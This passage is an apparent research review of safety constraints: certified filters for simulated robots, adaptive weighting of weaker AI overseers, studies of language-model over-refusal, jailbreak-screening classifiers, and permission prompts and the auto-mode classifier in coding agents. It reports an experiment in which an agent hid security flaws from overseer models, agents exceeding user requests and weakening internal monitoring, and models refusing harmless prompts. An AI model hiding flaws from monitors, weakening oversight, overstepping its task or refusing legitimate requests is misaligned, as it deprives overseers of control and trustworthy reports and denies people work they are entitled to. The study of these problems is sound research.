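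Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 were certified. None of the certified policies exceeded the 5% limit in 200 further episodes each. Every policy trained with the better of two learning algorithms to fly the drones or balance a pole on a cart passed without a margin, and removing the margin did not reduce reward. Removing it made little difference because these policies rarely came close enough to the limits to need one.

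The legged robots needed more caution. With the margin from the end of training, the walking robot broke its speed limit at least once in about 80% of episodes. It qualified for a certificate only with a margin two to four times as large, which cut its average reward from 2,546 to 318 because it mostly moved slowly. The same test can therefore give developers a reason to drop a margin or to enlarge it.

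The list of margins must be chosen carefully. On the cart, every policy failed at the largest margin because no action could satisfy all the limits, so the procedure stopped before it reached the margins that worked. A second list succeeded, but trying twice raised the permitted chance of a mistake from 5% to 10%.

A larger margin may also not help if the filter doesn't look far enough ahead. One simulated robot had to turn before it could push away from a wall, but its filter planned only one step ahead. With the algorithm that had done better on the drones, the robot was unsafe in 26% of episodes, and none of the five policies could be certified at any margin. With the other algorithm, the robot was unsafe in 10% of episodes, and three of the five policies could be certified.

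The certificate needs hundreds of complete episodes for each margin, some of which may end in failure, so it is much easier to obtain in a simulator than on a real drone. All of Kushwaha and Biron's results come from simulation. A certificate also stops being valid when anything about the system changes. When they made the three-dimensional drone 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every episode. Giving the filter an accurate physical model of the original drone did not help, because the extra weight used up half the thrust available for corrections.

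### Comparing the filter with penalties

Kushwaha and Biron also trained agents that had no filter but lost reward for every violation, and varied the weight of this penalty. The table gives the average reward for four of their eight main tasks, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets, or of unsafe steps for the walking robot.

| Task | Penalty × 0.1 | Standard penalty | Penalty × 10 | Koopman filter |
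|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, tracking | 139 (56%) | 136 (1%) | 135 (0%) | 136 (0%) |
| 2D drone, tracking | 217 (0%) | 209 (0%) | 116 (1%) | 214 (0%) |
| 3D drone, tracking | 205 (0%) | 192 (0%) | 75 (0%) | 213 (0%) |
| Walking robot | 2,882 (0%) | 2,697 (0%) | 902 (0%) | 2,540 (2.4%) |

No single penalty weight suited every task. The heaviest penalty made the cart safe with almost no loss of reward, but it cut reward by 44% to 61% on the drone tasks, where the standard penalty was already safe. A team that used it on a drone would have good reason to loosen it. The lightest penalty worked best on the drone tasks but was dangerous on the cart. On the walking robot, the light and standard penalties both beat the filter on reward and safety.

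The filter's lead on the three-dimensional drone is smaller than it looks, because the figures in brackets count only violations of the limits built into the filter, which on this task meant the altitude floor. The filtered drone broke another limit, such as speed or angle, in 12.6% of steps, while the agents with the standard penalty broke none. When the researchers added a penalty for breaking any of the limits, these violations disappeared and the reward fell from 213 to 204, the same as for an agent with an adjustable penalty and no filter.

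Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their method still needs tuning for each task, though the tuning is now of limits and margins instead of the penalty weight. The method gives a team an explicit list of what the filter protects and a test of whether the filter protects it. The test also works on policies trained without the filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed unchanged, and 114 passed with a filter added after training.

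### Adjusting a penalty after each outcome

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Their method lets weaker AI models supervise a stronger one. The strong model proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them must be a safe default, such as doing nothing. The overseers score every action too, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

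usefulness − λ × penalty

After each action, it observes the loss, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the target rate of harmful actions and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the default never does harm and that the overseers always score the other actions at least slightly differently from the default.

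The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions for each problem, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to hide. The overseers' scores came from ten reviews by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which saw only four other files for context in each review.

| Target rate of flawed solutions | Actual rate | Problems solved |
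|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, but the method recovered little of the lost performance. At the 5% target, the agent solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than the safe default, out of a possible gain of 17 points. The main downside of each further point was more flawed solutions. The method did better in a text adventure game, where the overseers watched for unethical choices. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of reward.

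The updates loosen and tighten the constraint but don't refine it, because the overseers never get better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Better overseers would refine it. Overman and Bayati show that the weight needed to exclude every harmful action is at most B/κ, where B is the most usefulness an action can add over the default and κ is the smallest penalty the overseers give to a harmful action. If the overseers learn to separate harmful actions from the default twice as clearly, κ doubles and half the weight is enough.

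Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters. The method also depends on someone discovering each loss. In the software test, the researchers knew which solutions were flawed because they had requested the flaws. In ordinary use, a flaw that the overseers miss may go unnoticed for months. The system would then record the action as harmless and lower λ, which makes the next flaw more likely to get through.

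## Experiments on refusal in language models

Engineers can write down the limit that a robot's filter enforces, but a language model learns its limit from examples, so even its developer doesn't know exactly where that limit lies. Researchers have to find it by sending the model prompts and counting how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones.

### How a model learns to refuse

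*Llama 2* (2023) describes the three stages in which Meta trained its chat models to refuse harmful requests. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, along with safe answers to them, and the model learned to imitate the safe answers. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators picked the safest of several answers to a prompt, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the chat model learned to write answers that the second model scored highly. Finally, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before dangerous prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained it to give similar answers without the instruction.

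In all three stages, the model is trained on many dangerous prompts followed by refusals. Words like "kill" and "bomb" are common in those prompts and rare elsewhere, so a model can do well in training by reacting to the words instead of the intent behind them. Only adding harmless prompts that contain the same words would correct this.

Meta kept about 900,000 training examples of helpful answers fixed and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The worst answers gradually disappeared and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model refused harmless prompts more often. False refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe (a sweet).

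Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with far less data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained an earlier Llama model on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model did no worse on standard tests of ability, so a developer who tested only ability and responses to harmful prompts would have seen no reason to stop adding safety examples.

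Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data contained too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Meta added such prompts when it trained Llama 3, and reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that larger models were better at telling them from harmful ones.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

The two best-known tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The first, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including figures of speech, video games and historical events. It also has 200 harmful counterparts that differ by only a few words, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". People marked each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer.

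With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that mention violence in a safe context, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% overall and partial refusals to 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

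These results influenced both developers whose models did badly. Meta's researchers loosened their model's constraints by dropping the system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism. The French company Mistral's model had the opposite problem. It refused almost nothing and complied with even the most dangerous prompts. After Röttger and colleagues told Mistral, the company offered a more restrictive version with a protective system prompt. That version fully refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.8% for the original.

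*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated prompt writing. A model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five that sound risky but should be harmless. Three other models then voted on which ones were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including one that asks how to keep assets hidden by legitimate means. About 1,000 of them form a hard set, each of which at least three leading models had refused. Another 600 prompts are harmful.

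Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts and the January 2024 version refused 13%, but the newer version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues conclude that the improvement made the model less safe, so it came at least partly from loosening the safety constraints.

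System prompts that told models to be safe made them refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The 2024 version's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that strengthening the internal signals associated with refusal also raised both kinds of refusal.

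### Whether all models lie on one curve

If every model lay on the same tradeoff curve, developers could reduce over-refusal only by accepting more harmful answers. The largest test of this so far is *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026). It reports testing 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, although its full results list 22.

The experiments used every prompt in OR-Bench and XSTest, about 251,000 statements on social groups from the ToxiGen dataset (half of them hateful), and 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia from the BOLD dataset. These produced more than 7.1 million responses. Two language models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The table shows the main judge's results for some of the tested models on OR-Bench.

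| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The models do not all follow the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B gave no harmful answers to 655 harmful prompts and refused only about one in 600 harmless ones. Just two models refused fewer harmless prompts, and both gave harmful answers to about one in seven harmful prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures. Llama-3-8B refused far more harmless prompts than Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, but was no safer on this test, so its level of safety did not require that much over-refusal.

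Al Hasan and Biswas say that a model's over-refusal rate carries "essentially no information" about how often it gives harmful answers, based on a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates. But that figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in their published OR-Bench results is about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers, though only weakly and with many exceptions.

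The correlation of 0.89 in OR-Bench seems to contradict Al Hasan and Biswas's results because the two studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted how many harmful prompts a model refused, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted how many led to harmful answers. Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too, but a model can also avoid harm without refusing, such as when it answers a hateful question by correcting its premise.

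Some of the audit's other conclusions are less well supported. It reports that error rates are stable within each family of models and attributes this to developers' safety training. But on OR-Bench, over-refusal in the Llama family ranged from 11.12% to 0.26%, and the statistical test on the families did not reach significance. The claim that models protect disabled people less than other groups is based largely on Airavata, which gave harmful answers to 9% of ToxiGen prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave fewer harmful answers about that group than about any other.

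The audit gives more convincing evidence that mentioning a group can trigger a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people, about twice its average for that set. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to reply because the answer might seem discriminatory.

### What the training examples teach

If models learn to over-refuse from their training examples, changing those examples should reduce over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by editing the answers in a safety training set. Most answers consisted of a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim trained the same models on versions with only the stock sentence, only the reason, or both. Each version contained 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The table shows the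 results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are standard sets of harmful prompts.

| What the safety examples contained | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

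Removing the stock sentence from the training refusals nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts the model answered. A model trained on both the stock sentence and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained only on reasons explained it and still declined to explain how to blow up a house. Kim and Kim argue that the same few words follow every dangerous prompt, so the model links them to surface features those prompts share. A reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead depends on what the person asked.

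The change mostly refined the model's refusals, but it let through a few more harmful requests. With reasons that named the act, a Mistral model answered 83% of the harmless XSTest prompts instead of 49%, and 8% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts instead of none. On four tests that include disguised requests, models trained only on reasons did about as well as those trained on both parts.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) shows that narrow safety training can make a model refuse too much. Training a model to refuse harmful political prompts cut its rate of unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%. But its false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so it may have become safer mainly by refusing far more of everything. Adding training prompts that were harmless but close to the boundary with harmful ones reduced false refusals on separate test prompts from 33% to 4%, though it also reduced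 correct refusals from 92% to 88%. Developers can use collections such as *FalseReject* (2025), which has 16,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, for this kind of training.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

Some models still over-refuse after being trained on helpful answers to harmless prompts that sound alarming. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an explanation based on how examples affect one another during training.

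Each example has a *gradient*, a list of numbers that determines how training on it changes the model's parameters. Because refusals are so alike, the gradients of harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. For a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, suppose g_refuse is the gradient for teaching the model to refuse it, g_help the gradient for teaching it to help, and g_harmful the average gradient of the harmful examples. One small training step on the harmful examples then changes the model's preference for refusing the harmless prompt by about

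η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

where η is the step size and the dot measures how far two gradients point the same way. If the overlap with g_harmful is 0.6 for refusing and 0.2 for helping, each step raises the preference for refusal by 0.4η. The researchers measured this kind of imbalance in Llama 2. Every lesson in refusing harmful prompts therefore also pushed the model towards refusing similar harmless ones.

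GOAL is a training method that removes the part of the helpful examples' gradients that lies along the main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. It also trains the model to keep its internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. The experiments covered three older models and used 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Before training, Llama-2-7B answered 26% of a held-out part of OR-Bench's hard set. Ordinary training on the same 500 examples raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. The model's score on a collection of four safety tests was 99.8% before training, 97.9% after ordinary training and 98.6% after GOAL.

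About four-fifths of the improvement on that model therefore came from the examples, not the new method. On Gemma-7B, however, ordinary training lowered the share answered from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. GOAL also did better than ordinary training on two sets of harmless prompts that weren't in the training data. But these results don't directly test the explanation, because the push towards refusal in the formula comes from the harmful examples' gradients, which GOAL leaves unchanged.

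### Deciding before the reasoning starts

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to consider whether a request is harmful. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) found that training models to reflect on safety before they respond reduced false refusals without making them less safe. Llama-2-7B refused fewer harmless prompts as more of its safety training examples included such a reflection. Larger models improved more than smaller ones.

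Long reasoning about how to carry out a task can weaken refusal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that several DeepSeek models were much safer with the reasoning switched off. Their method, PreSafe, trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. A small classifier first learns which requests to refuse from a safer model, such as the same model without reasoning. The reasoning model then learns to represent that decision internally as it reads the request. The classifier is needed only for training, so it doesn't slow the finished model down.

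The experiments compared PreSafe with SafeChain and R2D, two earlier methods that train models to reason safely. Six reasoning models were tested on 500 ordinary instructions and 313 harmful requests. The table gives the average results across the six models.

| Method | Ordinary instructions refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.0% | 51.9% |
| SafeChain | 6.6% | 45.4% |
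| R2D | 46.6% | 90.5% |
| PreSafe | 10.4% | 94.7% |

R2D and PreSafe refused similar shares of the harmful requests, but R2D also refused nearly half of the ordinary instructions. A company using R2D would have good reason to give up the protection, although PreSafe provides similar protection with far fewer false refusals. PreSafe also largely preserved performance on mathematics and science tests, while R2D reduced it. SafeChain made the models slightly more willing to answer both harmful and ordinary requests.

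The false refusal rates are surprisingly high for ordinary instructions. Even the untrained models refused 9%, compared with about 0.05% for Llama 2 on its ordinary prompts. The automated judge may have counted other kinds of unhelpful answer as refusals. The study also included no harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is usually worst. PreSafe still failed to refuse 14% to 25% of a set of requests disguised to get past a model's training.

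### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these methods still train a model to sort requests into those it answers and those it refuses. OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, instead scores the model's answers. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that rises with helpfulness and falls when an answer is unsafe, with a larger penalty for more serious harm. The model can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by explaining why it cannot go into detail and suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

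One of the two similar fireworks prompts described earlier got a full answer, and the other got a refusal. With safe completion, the model could respond to both by explaining what licensed operators do and which rules apply, while leaving out the wiring details. The model earns some reward for this answer regardless of who asked, so it has less need to guess the user's intent.

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in controlled experiments, and also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Safe-completion models were safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and their remaining unsafe answers were less severe. If a model misjudges a user's intent, its answer does less damage when it leaves out the most dangerous details. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many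 other ways.

Safe completion also makes over-refusal harder to count. An answer that leaves out the wiring details might be classed as a partial refusal under XSTest's rules, even though it may be all a hobbyist needs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that "refusal is a false binary".

### Screening with separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its conversations with a separate classifier. Anthropic trains its *Constitutional Classifiers* on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and block. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, especially universal jailbreaks that work on many dangerous questions.

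In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that a version of its classifier system blocked a wide range of jailbreaks, including kinds it had not seen in training. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage successor. A probe that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system added 3.5% to the compute used.

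Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would therefore reach the second stage, which would block about 500. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive because a false alarm from it only requires some extra computing. But if the probe misses a dangerous query, the better classifier never checks it.

The new system also appears to miss fewer harmful requests. Testers who attacked it found serious weaknesses at a lower rate than in any other version compared, and none found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Fewer refusals together with fewer discovered weaknesses are good evidence that the classifier was refined. The two refusal figures are not directly comparable, because one is an increase per conversation and the other is a rate per query, and they come from different samples and models. A better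 classifier also doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep refusals this low, as the much broader safeguards on Fable 5 showed.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Tests of over-refusal become easier for models as developers respond to them. Cui and colleagues found that by 2024, Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts. Refusals on their own hard set soon fell too, from 96% for Llama-2-70B to 38% for Llama-3-70B and 3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers now use prompts from both benchmarks to train models, as the GOAL study did. A low refusal rate may therefore mean only that a model has learned to handle this style of prompt, although a rate as high as the 74% in *Safety for Whom?* still shows a problem.

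Some of the supposedly harmless prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues found that their panel of three models passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the finished set could be harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts. A model with perfect judgement would refuse those, so it could score worse than the several models that refused 0.04% to 0.3% of prompts in the May 2026 audit, and differences between models at that level mean little.

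The problem may be worse in the hard set, because a prompt that three leading models refuse is more likely to be harmful than one they all answer. The choice of judges matters too. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge because it was too conservative, and it refused 91% of the hard set. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the judging panel, yet it refused 88% of the hard prompts that the panel had judged safe.

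Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. In the audit, the correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusals but only 0.356 for harmful answers. One judge found harmful answers to 0.11% of the hateful ToxiGen prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, and the other found ten times as many. To check which judge was more reliable, one of the researchers reviewed 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reported siding with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Those counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50 answers, and according to the appendix, the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest. A developer can therefore measure a fall in false refusals quite precisely, but may be unable to tell whether harmful answers have doubled.

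Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how often people are refused. Suppose one request in 500 is harmless but sounds dangerous, and a model refuses 40% of these and no other harmless requests. It scores badly on a benchmark of such requests, but it wrongly refuses only 0.08% of all requests, which most people will hardly notice. But if one in five of a toxicologist's requests is a harmless question about poisons that sounds dangerous, the model will wrongly refuse 8% of the toxicologist's requests. The average rate on real traffic can therefore be very low while a small group of professionals has a strong reason to find a way around the constraint.

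## How users respond to permission prompts

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and operate other software to finish a programming task. Some commands can delete a database, so developers often constrain the agent to ask for the user's approval before running each one. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default for most users until August 2026.

The constraint is very conservative, because nearly all the commands are harmless. Each prompt takes a few seconds to read, and the agent does nothing until the user answers, so the user cannot leave it to work alone. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one software practitioner said that answering every request "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Users can also loosen this constraint themselves, often with one click.

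### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company suggests that many users approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them carefully. Dangerous commands are rare, so a user who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design.

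Users' settings are better evidence because they show people giving up the check altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had used the mode that turns prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

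Some of these rules come close to refining the constraint. A rule that allows a code formatter removes prompts about something the user has good reason to think is safe. But a rule that allows every Python command loosens the constraint, because a Python program can also delete files. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent to allowing any shell command. It does not make clear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with a rule, but broad rules are common either way.

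*Always allow* buttons have a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes them as the most common way for production agents to interrupt users less, and the worst for long-term security. Each click only adds to what the agent may do, so protection shrinks in small steps, as in Rasmussen's account of drift.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. These counts can't show how much turning prompts off increases the risk, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

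Some users who stop approving each command may still be supervising the agent by watching for problems instead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Whether users read what they approve

In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges.

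Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavier users see more prompts and more problems. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they probably understate inattention.

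Anthropic tested behaviour directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.)

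The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls *auto mode*, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had rejected. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the low rates to habit, but tiredness during the session can explain only a small part of them, because testers missed about 83% even near the start. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had answered at least 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked through prompts faster from the beginning.

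The testers had little reason to be careful, because they worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and an approved command could not harm them. Anthropic also sells the classifier that did better in the comparison, and it did not report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the experiment. The result is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands during routine work, but the 13.6% may be too low for developers protecting their own systems.

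People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

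That experiment made careful review easier. Prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the session ended after 18 actions. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. A developer who has approved 50 harmless shell commands has much less reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

### When asking less often protects more

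If each prompt makes a reviewer less attentive, a stricter rule can let more dangerous actions through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A reviewer who has to check all 1,000 might catch only 10% of the dangerous ones, and so stop 1. If a filter sends the reviewer just 50 commands, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches half of the dangerous commands they see, they stop 4. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and also concludes that beyond some point, asking more often makes the outcome less safe. The paper did not test people, so that point is still unknown.

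Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to stop users from approving actions that go too far. One group set standing rules of *allow*, *ask* or *never* for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. When the software asked about such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected already. The comparison is imperfect, because participants saw only the prompts that their own rules called for, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment.

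Older safeguards have produced similar behaviour. *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (Weingart et al., 2003) covered 3,481 alerts at five practices. Doctors overrode 91% of the drug allergy alerts and 89% of those for serious drug interactions. They were much more likely to override an alert when renewing a prescription than when writing a new one. Reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts inappropriate, so many overrides were reasonable, and Weingart and colleagues concluded that the system gave alerts too readily.

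Machine guards are harder to dismiss than alerts because someone usually has to remove or disable them. But HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers, estimated in a 2006 survey report that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines.

### How auto mode decides

Companies have their own reasons to want a middle ground between asking every time and never asking. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, disliked the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to turn them off. An engineer there built a tool that automatically approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

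Auto mode works in a similar way, but usually without the person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search files run without review, as do commands that the user has approved with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as those that allow any Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can normally inspect and undo them with version control.
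3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer way to continue.

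The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier, and keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching it. However, the classifier's input may not show who owns a job that a command would cancel.

More than twenty blocking rules cover destroying data, sending it outside the company, disabling logs, and changing the agent's own permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during coding tasks, though according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not consider these its most severe incidents.

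### More misses in exchange for fewer interruptions

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With both stages, false positives fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

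By these figures, the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions it received and about 11% of the dangerous ones. It is good at telling the two apart, but the whole system is still looser than the first stage alone. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases. The true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Under the old rule, a false positive interrupted the user. In auto mode, the agent normally retries once after a wrong block, and the user may never notice. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a session with 500 harmless actions, the first stage alone would produce about 42 wrong blocks, compared with about two for both stages together, so with only the first stage the prompts would soon return.

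Whether this exchange improves safety depends on what the user did before. Someone who had turned all prompts off now has a filter that stops most dangerous actions. Anthropic acknowledges that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, and does not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful review of important infrastructure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

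Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that later versions start in it on every plan. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.

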